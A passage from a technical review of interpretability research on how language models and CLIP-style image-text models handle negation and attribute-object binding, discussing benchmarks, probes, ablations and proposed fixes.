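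The two targets also differ in size, because almost any mammal, bird or insect is incompatible with "amphibian", but only a few words relate to amphibians. If the attention output merely favoured common animals, the labelling model could count "dog" as evidence of construction even if "not" played no part in producing it. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the same procedure finds "not Y" words on the "indeed" prompts, or when the words come from one prompt and the negated phrase from another. Without such a baseline, the 80% figure is hard to interpret.

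To compare the two mechanisms directly, researchers could remove from layer 14's attention output only the part that raises "solid", or only the part that lowers "gas", and measure which removal impairs negation more. The existing ablations remove both parts together, so they show that the model needs this output to handle negation, but not how much of the effect comes from construction and how much from suppression.

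### Negation in newer models

Models much stronger than 7-billion-parameter base models also often give the same answer when a question is negated. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight instruction-following models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". It used 105,048 pairs of questions built from six existing benchmarks, with one question in each pair negated by "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always stayed in the right category, for example by naming another city.

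Some of these repetitions may be reasonable. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a person might take the "not" for a mistake and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues filtered the questions for grammar and clarity, but their instructions explicitly allowed questions that nobody would ask in ordinary conversation.

The same difficulty affects *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Guessing would score near 50%, so these results suggest that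 the models mostly answered as if "not" were missing. They may have failed to register the word, or they may have treated the question as an invitation to agree, which "Is it not correct that ...?" often is in English. Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which examines moral dilemmas, separates failures to register a negation from a tendency to agree with the question.

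When a prompt states how to interpret "not", the best models can apply the rule without error. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles that came with such a rule. Suppose Alice is at home if Bob is not, and Bob is at home if Alice is not. Whether Alice is at home depends on the rule. The answer is yes if she only has to be at home in one consistent scenario, no if she has to be at home in all of them, and "undefined" under a rule with three truth values. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 prompts that included a rule correctly. Three open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the rule.

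Claude Sonnet 5 may do so much better here because the puzzles state the rule, and models that reason in writing can work through it step by step. A model that does this doesn't need to combine "not" with a phrase in a single pass through its layers, which is the process Zhou and colleagues studied.

### Weaker retrieval and favourite answers

Yoon and colleagues also examined that process in four open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. They measured how far each intervention moved the gap between the two answers ("Paris" and "Madrid") back towards its value without "not", where 100% is a full return.

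The route they found is indirect, as in the earlier study. Information from "not" passes to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. It then passes from those and other words to the final token, mainly in layers 22 to 25. Interrupting the main links on this route moved the gap back by 15% to 22%, while interrupting the direct link from "not" to the final token moved it by 1.3%.

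Adding "not" shifted the hidden state at the final token in nearly the same direction for questions about cities, colours and people. Yoon and colleagues averaged these shifts and subtracted the average from the hidden state. Gemma 3 12B then returned to the answer it gave without "not" in up to 48.6% of cases at the best layer. A direction shared by so many questions cannot specify a particular answer, such as Madrid or Paris. It seems to act as a general signal to change the answer, and later components determine the new one.

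The effect was much weaker in other models. In Qwen3.5 9B, subtracting the average raised the share of original answers only from 1.1% to 11.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B it made no difference at layer 24, where Yoon and colleagues ran their main test. At layer 14, in a follow-up on factual questions, it moved the gap back by 21%.

Three kinds of component respond to the signal in Gemma 3 12B:

- Some attention heads normally retrieve the answer by attending to "Spain", and under negation they attend to it less. In one such head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
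- Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and support cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward layers raise particular candidates, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was.

Yoon and colleagues restored five selected heads and 256 selected neurons to the values they have without "not", which moved the gap back by 35%. Restoring random components moved it back by about 2%. No single head accounts for much of the effect. When they restored only what the head in the example retrieves from words like "Spain", the gap moved by less than 1%.

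Promoting an alternative answer is only part of what the 256 neurons do. They favour "Paris" over "Madrid" largely by lowering the probability of "Madrid". When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that "not" causes in these neurons, the probability of the original answer fell by a factor of almost 4,000, while that of the alternative fell by a factor of about 3.

The finding about favourite candidates is relevant to the construction hypothesis. If the neurons promote "Paris" whether the question excludes Madrid or Rome, they reflect the category and the model's default answer, and carry little information about what the question excludes. "America" after "not in Asia" might be such a default. Researchers could check by changing the excluded item within one category. If the model builds a representation of "not Y", the promoted words should change with Y, and "not in America" should no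 longer promote "America".

### Why the correction fails

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and when it was their usual answer for the category. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is present in failures but too weak. The head whose attention fell to 8.6% in successful cases showed a drop only to 17.2% in unsuccessful ones. In a set of failed cases, strengthening the changes in the selected heads and neurons reduced repetitions from 100% to 58%, and the neurons accounted for most of the reduction.

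This account is compatible with the shortcut heads of Zhou and colleagues. Support for "frog" and the correction against it add up in the final logits, so a wrong answer can come from too much support or too little correction. Weakening the support helps, and so does strengthening the correction, but neither result shows whether failures differ from successes in the support or in the correction. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the answer-retrieving heads gave stronger support in failed cases and found no sign of it in any of the four models, so the link with confidence remains a correlation.

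Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, assumes that the correction points in the right direction and only needs to be larger. It computes target logits for the negated question as

target = original + β × (negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the model's logits without and with "not", and β is at least 1. The method picks the smallest β at which some other word beats the original answer by as much as the original answer had led before. With the invented logits above, "frog" led "dog" by 9 − 4 = 5. At β = 2.5, the target for "frog" is 9 + 2.5 × (7 − 9) = 4 and the target for "dog" is 4 + 2.5 × (6 − 4) = 9, so "dog" now leads by 5. A more confident original answer requires a larger reversal. The model then learns to match the targets, with a penalty for changing its predictions on questions without negation.

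Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on one of the six benchmarks. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Over 97% of the changed answers stayed in the right category, and average performance on general tests fell by less than half a point. When they instead trained the model on specified alternative answers, it changed its answers about as often, but on the training benchmark it gave the same answer about 92% of the time in a typical category. Two methods that penalised the original answer often produced answers of the wrong kind. The new method's success is consistent with the gap between sensitivity and accuracy, since its training targets come from the model's own response to "not".

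### A disputed result from GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 12 layers. They compared how probable a target word was after an affirmative beginning and after its negated counterpart:

score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

They treat a positive score as a failure, which is hard to justify. If the target is "Paris" and the beginnings are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a positive score means that "not" made "Paris" less probable, as it should. By their count, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals, with an average score of 2.04. But these scores mean that "not" reduced the probability of the target in every case, typically by a factor of nearly 8.

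How to interpret their interventions depends on the same question. Ablating a few heads in layers 4 to 6 raised the score, which they read as damage to the processing of negation. If the sign is reversed, the result means that the heads had been suppressing the effect of "not", much like the shortcut heads in larger models. But inserting activations from the affirmative sentence into the same heads raised the score further, although this should have made the two sentences more alike and brought the score closer to zero. Neither reading explains all the results. On an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs, the ablation instead lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

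The GPT-2 experiments do support locating negation in the middle layers. A few heads there mattered for several forms of negation, while ablating random heads had little effect. The larger studies also found the decisive attention in the middle layers. Their results match best on Llama 3.1 8B, where Zhou and colleagues found the largest effect around layer 14, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the general negation signal worked best at layer 13.

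### Scope, "unhappy" and "nobody"

None of these experiments tests whether a model applies "not" to the right part of a sentence. "The animal that is not a dog is asleep" and "The animal that is a dog is not asleep" contain the same words, so a model that only registered "not" somewhere near "dog" could confuse them. Zhou and colleagues placed "not" directly before the phrase it negates, and Yoon and colleagues removed questions in which the scope of "not" was unclear. Al Mofael and colleagues list scope and double negation as future work.

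How models compute other forms of negation is also an open question. Zhou and colleagues name "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody" as cases they did not study. "Unhappy" may not need any combining step, because a model can learn it as a single word. Hasan and colleagues found a difference between "incorrect" and "not correct" that could reflect this contrast between learning one word and combining two, but the rhetorical reading of their questions could equally explain it. The three studies traced negation only in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and for the strongest models there are only test scores.

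Most of the prompts also require the model to name a substitute, such as another animal, city or colour. A sentence such as "There is no dog on the sofa" requires no substitute, so a model could handle it without promoting any alternative, as long as it answered "no" when later asked about a dog. The mechanisms found so far explain how a model moves from one answer to another, but not whether it keeps a record of what the sentence ruled out.

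## Why image-text matching models behave like bags of words

When an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP often cannot tell the right caption from one that swaps the two colours. The two captions contain the same words and differ only in which colour belongs to which object, which researchers call attribute-object binding. The main suspected cause of this failure is the way CLIP is trained.

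### Contrastive training

CLIP trains on image-caption pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768 pairs. It scores every image in the batch against every caption. If s(j, k) is the score of image j with caption k, the loss for image j is

loss(j) = −log [ exp(s(j, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j, k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss is low when an image's own caption scores well above the others. A matching term compares each caption with all the images.

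Suppose a batch has three captions and τ is 1. A photograph of a grazing horse scores 8 with "the horse eats the grass" and 2 with each of two captions about other things. The loss is log(1 + 2e⁻⁶), or about 0.005, so it can hardly fall further. If one of the other captions were "the grass eats the horse" and also scored 8, the loss would be about 0.69, and training would push the two captions' scores apart. But web captions rarely come in such pairs, and a random batch is unlikely to contain both. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can therefore reach a low loss from content words alone.

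The simplest bag-of-words matching model gives each word a vector and adds the vectors together. In this example, each vector has four numbers, which stand for horse, dog, eats and grass. The vector for "the" is all zeros, and the photograph's vector is (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.8).

| Caption | Sum of word vectors | Score with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The horse eats the grass | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
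| The grass eats the horse | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| The dog eats the grass | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.3 |

The first two captions have the same vector, so they get the same score for every image, however good the image encoder is. CLIP's real text encoder is a transformer that receives the words in order, so its design doesn't force it to ignore word order.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little a model gains from binding, using a simpler loss than CLIP's that compares each image with a single wrong caption. If a fraction r of the wrong captions contain the same words as the right one, a model that ignores how the words pair up has a loss of at most r × log 2, plus a term that is tiny when all other captions are easy to rule out. For r = 1 in 10,000, the first term is 0.00007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing. The bound doesn't carry over directly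 to CLIP, which compares each image with thousands of wrong captions at once and is therefore more likely to include one with the same words.

CLIP's similarity score is a limited mismatch signal. With the photograph of the cat, "a dog on the sofa" should score lower than "a cat on the sofa", but the score depends mostly on which things the caption names and much less on how the caption arranges them. The score also has no natural threshold for a mismatch, because training only teaches CLIP which of several captions fits best, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

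### Three benchmarks and a flaw in the first

The tests that established this behaviour date from 2022 and 2023. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 hand-written items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 30.75% of items, compared with 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. It picked the right image for both captions in only 10.5% of items, where guessing would again give 25%. A bag of words would produce this pattern because both captions would have nearly the same vector, so the model would prefer the same image for both and get one of them wrong.

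Winoground is also hard for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. One part swaps attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"), another swaps the two things in a relation, and a third scrambles the caption. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of attribute cases and 63% of relation cases, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also tested whether CLIP could match 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes, to their captions. It ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images, and for 34.1% after they shuffled the words of every caption. They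 call such losses marginal. This one is about a third, but a model that depended on sentence structure would have lost far more.

The proposed remedy, NegCLIP, is CLIP trained further on batches that include swapped captions and similar-looking images. This training raised the relation score from 63% to 81%. However, that score is an average that weights every relation equally, and almost two thirds of the relation cases involve "to the left of" or "to the right of", on which NegCLIP still scored 50%.

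A more serious problem with ARO is that wrong captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ten tasks from benchmarks of this kind. One model rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

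Their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, removes this shortcut. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible wrong captions, people discarded any that happened to fit the image, and a final selection balanced the set so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the correct caption. The text-only models then scored about 50%. Apart from two CLIP models with little training data, the image-text models scored 91% to 97% when the wrong caption named a different object, but only 56% to 75% when it swapped two objects or attributes. People scored at least 99% on all three tests. The models were also weak (64% to 75%) when the wrong caption changed a relation, such as "standing" for "sitting". Word order can't explain that weakness, because the words themselves differ. The matching score is more sensitive to objects than to the relations between them.

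NegCLIP's gains shrank as well. On swapped captions made by the old rules, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 69% for a CLIP trained further on the same photographs without swapped captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the figures were 75% and 71%, so NegCLIP had apparently learned mostly to spot odd sentences.

### What each encoder holds

All these tests compare an image with a text, so a failure could arise in either encoder or in the comparison. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the encoders separately. They used three sets of computer-generated scenes, each with two objects:

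- CLEVR has 5,000 images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours.
- PUG:SPAR has 19,840 images of animals with four possible attributes, such as "blue" or "stone". Certain attributes always appear on the left and others on the right, so a probe could use position as a shortcut.
- PUG:SPARE, which they made to remove that shortcut, has 88,704 images of twelve animals in eight colours.

For each kind of object, a linear probe was trained to read the object's colour or other attribute from CLIP's final vector, once for images and once for captions. The test scenes paired coloured objects in combinations absent from training.

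| Dataset | CLIP picks the right caption over the swapped one | Probe on image vectors | Probe on caption vectors | Guessing, for the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

CLIP performs close to chance at matching colours to objects when it compares an image with a caption, but a probe on either the image vector or the caption vector almost always gives the right colour. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose to ten, the caption probes' accuracy stayed above 80%, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%.

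A search task gave a similar result. The images showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. Only the pairing of "red" with "sphere" distinguished it from the other objects. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors found it in over 80% of cases in scenes of up to 35 objects. CLIP itself performed at chance when matching images to captions, as did classifiers on an untrained copy of CLIP.

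Guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline for the first set of probe results, because a pure bag of words already narrows the choice to the two colours in the scene. On CLEVR, where both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, guessing between those two would be right about 56% of the time. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained fresh encoders only to list the colours present, without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. The researchers take the gap between these figures and CLIP's results as evidence that CLIP holds more than a bag of words. But both figures exceed 56%, so the control encoders also kept some binding that their training didn't require.

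In a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) rebuilt the vectors of whole scenes from average vectors of single objects and ran probes on the result. The probes scored 98% to 99% for CLIP on captions and PUG:SPARE images, and 82% to 90% for a random encoder. Probes can therefore read some binding from a network that has learned nothing about it. The search task is better evidence that CLIP's training contributes, because the untrained copy failed it.

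### Repairing the comparison with one matrix

A probe shows that binding is decodable, not that CLIP's score can make use of it. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore changed the score. CLIP computes the product i · t of an image vector i and a caption vector t, and they replaced it with

score = i · (A t)

where A is a single matrix. They left both encoders untouched and trained only A, contrastively, with swapped captions in the batches. If two captions had the same vector t, they would also have the same A t, and no matrix could separate them. Success therefore requires that the original vectors already differ in a way that relates to the images.

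Accuracy on held-out scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The matrix also made the two encoders' formats more similar. The cosine similarity between the image and caption probes' directions rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78, where 1 means identical. Both encoders represented binding, but in formats that CLIP's dot product could not compare.

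The gains on real photographs were smaller. Here the matrix and NegCLIP both learned from COCO.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 81% | 82% |
| ARO, word order on COCO (guessing: 20%) | 48% | 86% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 73% | 87% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 80% | 85% | 82% |
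| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 62% | 75% | 74% |

The ARO rows deserve little weight, because a model can solve much of that benchmark from the text alone. The last row is the most relevant, but only part of its gain comes from learning to tell swapped captions apart, since a matrix trained on COCO without swapped captions reached 69%.

Results with that second matrix also support the explanation from batch composition. When trained without swapped captions, it scored 59% on ARO's relations and 32% on word order, both below the original CLIP. On the synthetic scenes, leaving out the swapped captions made little difference (95%, 97% and 90%). CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so a large batch probably contains many swapped pairs by chance, and the ordinary loss then rewards binding.

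The COCO-trained matrix reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%. When the repair was tested, every pairing of a colour with a shape, such as "brown cube", had already appeared in training, and only the combinations of two objects were new. On an earlier dataset that withholds some pairings from training, the matrix was right in 1.29% of cases, and a CLIP with fully retrained encoders in 0.25%. The matrix seems to recover something closer to a list of known pairings than a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

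### Can one vector hold the structure?

A competing explanation is that the problem comes from how these models encode their inputs. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) present a proof that no model that, like CLIP, encodes each input as a single vector of length 1 can represent both the content of a scene and which attributes belong to which objects. They make the same argument for spatial relations and negation.

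The proof has two steps. First, an image of two objects should be as similar as possible to each object alone and as dissimilar as possible to everything else, so its vector is the (rescaled) sum of the two single-object vectors. Second, an attribute such as "red" shifts any object's vector by roughly the same amount in the same direction. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere therefore has the same vector as an image of a blue cube and a red sphere, cube + red + sphere + blue.

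Both steps assume more than the task requires. To recognise what is in a scene, a model only has to score present objects above absent ones, which leaves room in the vector for other information. And the shift for "red" can depend on the object. Let red and cube both be (1, 1), and blue and sphere both be (1, −1). Adding all four gives (4, 0) for either scene. If the model instead multiplies each colour by its shape, number by number, and then adds the objects, the results differ:

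| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |

An image vector of (2, 2) now scores 8 with the right caption and 0 with the swapped one. Lo states the requirements somewhat differently and proves that suitable vectors exist in general, and that they need only twice as many dimensions as the scene has objects. Any proof that such models cannot bind must therefore add an assumption.

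Uselis and colleagues found that models can learn such a scheme. They trained small two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and with enough variety in the data, the models handled pairings absent from training. The successful models combined concepts by multiplication. CLIP only partly resembles these models. Its scene vectors are close to sums of object vectors, which account for 75% to 92% of their variance, and this explains why probes work well. But the rule that turns "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube is irregular and differs from pairing to pairing. Two encoders that each memorise pairings won't necessarily produce matching vectors for a new one, which would explain the 1.29%.

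Measurements on existing models also suggest that the format is not the cause. A model has to place paraphrases close together, which limits how far apart it can place two captions that have the same words in a different order. Lo calculated this limit for the text encoders of 18 models, and the actual distance between such captions was only 25% to 35% of it.

A single vector can hold only a limited amount of nested structure, such as phrases within phrases. In the codes Lo analyses, the gap between a structure and its swapped version is 2 × b⁻ᴰ, where D is the depth of nesting and b is the number of parts at each level. In simulations with two parts per level and CLIP's 512 dimensions, these codes could resolve only two levels. This limit applies to codes that build vectors by repeated combination, so a model that memorised whole captions could avoid it.

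Kang and colleagues propose dropping the single vector and comparing every word of the caption with every patch of the image. They train a small network to read the resulting grid of similarities. Accuracy rose from 63% to 96% on a test with two coloured objects, but only from 60% to 64% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects, even with a language model to simplify the captions. *BindCLIP* (2026) reports that matching words to patches without further training does worse on SugarCrepe than ordinary CLIP. In "a blue cube and a red sphere", the word "blue" matches a blue patch whether it belongs to the cube or the sphere, so this kind of matching, like a bag of words, can detect that a colour is present but not which object has it.

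### Do generative models inherit the problem?

Many generative vision-language models use a CLIP-style image encoder, so they could inherit its weaknesses. But their attention heads can relate words to image patches directly, so they don't use CLIP's comparison between image and text. If the bag-of-words behavior comes mainly from that comparison, generative models could avoid it.

The direct evidence comes from a 2024 study by Campbell and colleagues, in which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at the search task that Koishigarina and colleagues later adopted. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same CLIP image encoder from which linear classifiers could detect the red sphere, so the language model may have had access to the information but not used it. However, the two experiments used different readouts and training, so comparing them can't show which part of LLaVA-1.5 failed.

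Newer models are much better at questions about images in general. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) uses the generative model Qwen3-VL to judge whether images retrieved by CLIP contain the right things, on the grounds that such models answer simple yes-or-no questions well. But a bag of concepts is enough to answer a question about presence, such as "Is there an umbrella?" To find out whether current generative models reliably bind attributes to objects, researchers would have to ask about scenes that contain the same objects and colours but pair them differently.

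## Negated captions in image-text matching models

The captions "a dog" and "no dog" share their only content word, so a model that treats captions as bags of words hardly distinguishes them. CLIP's training does little to teach it the difference. *Know "No" Better* (2025) finds that "no", "not" and "without" are under-represented in the web captions from which CLIP-style models learn. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation.

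### NegBench

The standard test is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). It has two main tasks and about 79,000 examples built from photographs, videos and chest X-rays.

In the retrieval task, a model ranks images by how well they match a caption with an added negation, such as "There is no x in the image", where x is absent but often accompanies the pictured objects. In the multiple-choice task, the model gets one image and four captions, only one of them correct. Some captions affirm ("This image includes a cat"), some negate ("This image does not include a dog"), and hybrid captions do both ("This image includes a cat but not a dog"). A language model rephrases the captions to vary the wording.

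On COCO photographs, CLIP ranked the right image among its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. It answered 39.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On VOC2007, another collection of photographs, it chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative, but only 3% of the time when it was purely negative.

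CLIP's score of 3% is far below chance, so it systematically ranks wrong captions above correct ones. For the photograph of the cat, "does not include a cat" ranks above "does not include a dog" because it mentions something visible. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2. Two medical models' scores on chest X-rays fell by 16 and 33 percentage points when the questions introduced negation.

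Alhamoud and colleagues also compared the caption vectors directly. They wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The affirmative and negated captions overlapped for CLIP and NegCLIP. A text-only sentence model separated them clearly, with one axis for the object and another for negation. A two-dimensional plot keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it can hide a small but consistent difference.

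### Why "no dog" finds dogs

An invented example shows how such a difference can exist without affecting the ranking. Suppose only two numbers in each vector affect the scores, one for dogs and one for negation. The caption "a dog" is (1, 0) and "no dog" is (0.96, 0.28). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.96. A photograph of a dog has the values (0.30, −0.05), and the photograph of the cat has (0.18, 0.05).

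| Caption | Dog photograph | Cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| "no dog" | 0.274 | 0.187 |
| "no dog", with the negation value multiplied by 5 | 0.218 | 0.243 |

The word "no" moves both scores in the right direction, but the dog photograph still ranks first for "no dog". The order reverses only when the negation value is more than four times as large.

With the same vectors, the model can still choose correctly between the first two captions for a given photograph, picking "a dog" for the dog and "no dog" for the cat. The dog value counts almost equally in both captions, so the small negation value determines the choice. Results on negation therefore depend heavily on whether a test has the model choose between images for one caption or between captions for one image.

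Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured the effect on COCO. The image rankings for "a X" and "no X" had a correlation of 0.94. CLIP detected objects well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for "a X". For "no X", images without the object should score higher, but the AUROC was 0.11, almost the reverse of the correct ranking. Five models with extra training on word order or negation scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

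Alshehri and colleagues then split the vector for "no X" into a part that points along "a X" and a remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the AUROC from 0.12 to about 0.66. Swapping remainders between objects reduced accuracy to chance, so the remainder depends on the object. CLIP's text encoder therefore captures some information about the negation of a particular object, but the signal is weak and only roughly correct.

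*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) attributes the failure to representing a caption as a single vector, and argues that no such vector can separate images without cats from images with cats. Its proof shows only that the score dividing the two groups cannot be positive. In the example, the vector (−1, 0) gives −0.30 to the dog photograph and −0.18 to the cat photograph, which is the right order for "no dog".

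*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) contains another impossibility proof, but it requires every true description to score exactly 1, which ranking does not require. In practice, though, a reversed vector scores so low that "no dog" would lose to almost any affirmative caption, including a false one such as "a piano".

### What retrieval scores measure

A model can improve on NegBench's retrieval task without handling negation any better. Sammani and colleagues point out that the benchmark counts only one image as correct for each caption, though many may fit. For example, COCO has several photographs that match a caption describing a clean, empty kitchen "with no person in sight". The score also depends on finding the right scene as well as handling the negation correctly.

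Qwen3-VL first judged whether an image matched the caption apart from its negation, and then whether the image contained the excluded object. According to the largest Qwen3-VL judge, CLIP's top image showed the right scene in 47.2% of cases, and the right scene without the excluded object in 40.3%. For NegCLIP, the figures were 62.0% and 53.1%. When the scene was right, the excluded object was absent about 85% of the time for both models, so NegCLIP's advantage came from finding the right scene more often. The 85% is high for models that mostly ignore "no", probably because most images lack the excluded object anyway.

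Two other results support this criticism. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on about 10 million ordinary web captions, which raised its retrieval score on negated captions from 48.0% to 54.5%. Adding negations to the training captions raised it only a little more, to 57.8%.

*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) deleted the negated part of each caption. CLIP then ranked the right image first in 29.4% of cases, up from 25.0% and close to its 30.4% for the original captions. The deletion improves the benchmark score even though a model that matches only "a kitchen" cannot tell kitchens with toasters from kitchens without them.

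### Where the text encoder processes "no"

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder. They used 490 images, each with a true and a false sentence that differed only in negation, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose the true sentence for 69% of the images. This is much better than its results on "no X", as expected when a test compares captions for one image.

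The researchers patched hidden states from the negated sentence into a run on the other sentence, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in score this restored. In the cases that CLIP clearly got right, patching had its effect at the word "no" up to layer 3. At layer 4 the effect moved to the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker, and from layer 8 it was mainly at the end marker, from which CLIP takes the caption's vector. An attention head in layer 4 that attends strongly to "no" appears to transfer the information from that word.

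This head and others like it attended to "no" as much when CLIP was wrong as when it was right, so a lack of attention to the word does not explain the errors. Some errors may come from the image encoder instead. CLIP's accuracy was 85% on images where the object filled at least a tenth of the picture. The tracing results cover only 153 pairs because the method needs a clear correct response to trace.

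### A probe that may only detect "not"

Sammani and colleagues decoded negation much more accurately. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end marker to tell original captions from negated ones. At layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate on held-out captions in all three versions of CLIP they tested. Quantmeyer and colleagues saw information about negation reach the end of the sentence at the same layer.

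But this may be another probe that only detects negating words. Because the wording varied, the probe can't be relying on one particular word, but it could still be detecting any of several, such as "no", "not" and "without". The result does show that the vectors differ consistently, even though they overlap in the two-dimensional plots.

To test whether CLIP represents what "not" applies to, the probe would have to answer a question about an object that doesn't appear in its training captions, such as whether a caption excludes a dog. The correct answers would be opposite for "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog", which contain the same words. The test would also need negations that don't exclude the dog, such as the double negation "{caption} is not absent", which *HANCLIP* (2026) includes among its prompts.

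The evidence on scope, meaning what a negation applies to, is indirect and mixed. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP learns negation better when training changes the early layers of the text encoder than when it changes the later ones. The paper suggests that early layers are better at identifying scope, but the comparison does not test this directly.

Alshehri and colleagues found that the remainder of the vector for a "neither A nor B" caption tended to score images containing the excluded objects higher than images without them (AUROC 0.17). Amplifying this remainder therefore could not help, although amplifying the remainder for "no X" did.

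### Steering towards negation

Sammani and colleagues also used their probe's weights to change CLIP's behaviour. They scaled the weights to length 1, giving a direction w, and replaced the hidden state h at every layer of the text encoder with

(1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This mixes h with a vector of the same length, ‖h‖w, so the steered state stays at a similar scale. They set α to 0.13, as larger values damaged the rest of the caption's meaning.

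The test used SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", with 25,000 images to search. The table gives the share of queries for which the top image showed the right scene without what the query excluded, according to judge models of three sizes.

| Model | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
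| CLIP trained on negated captions | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

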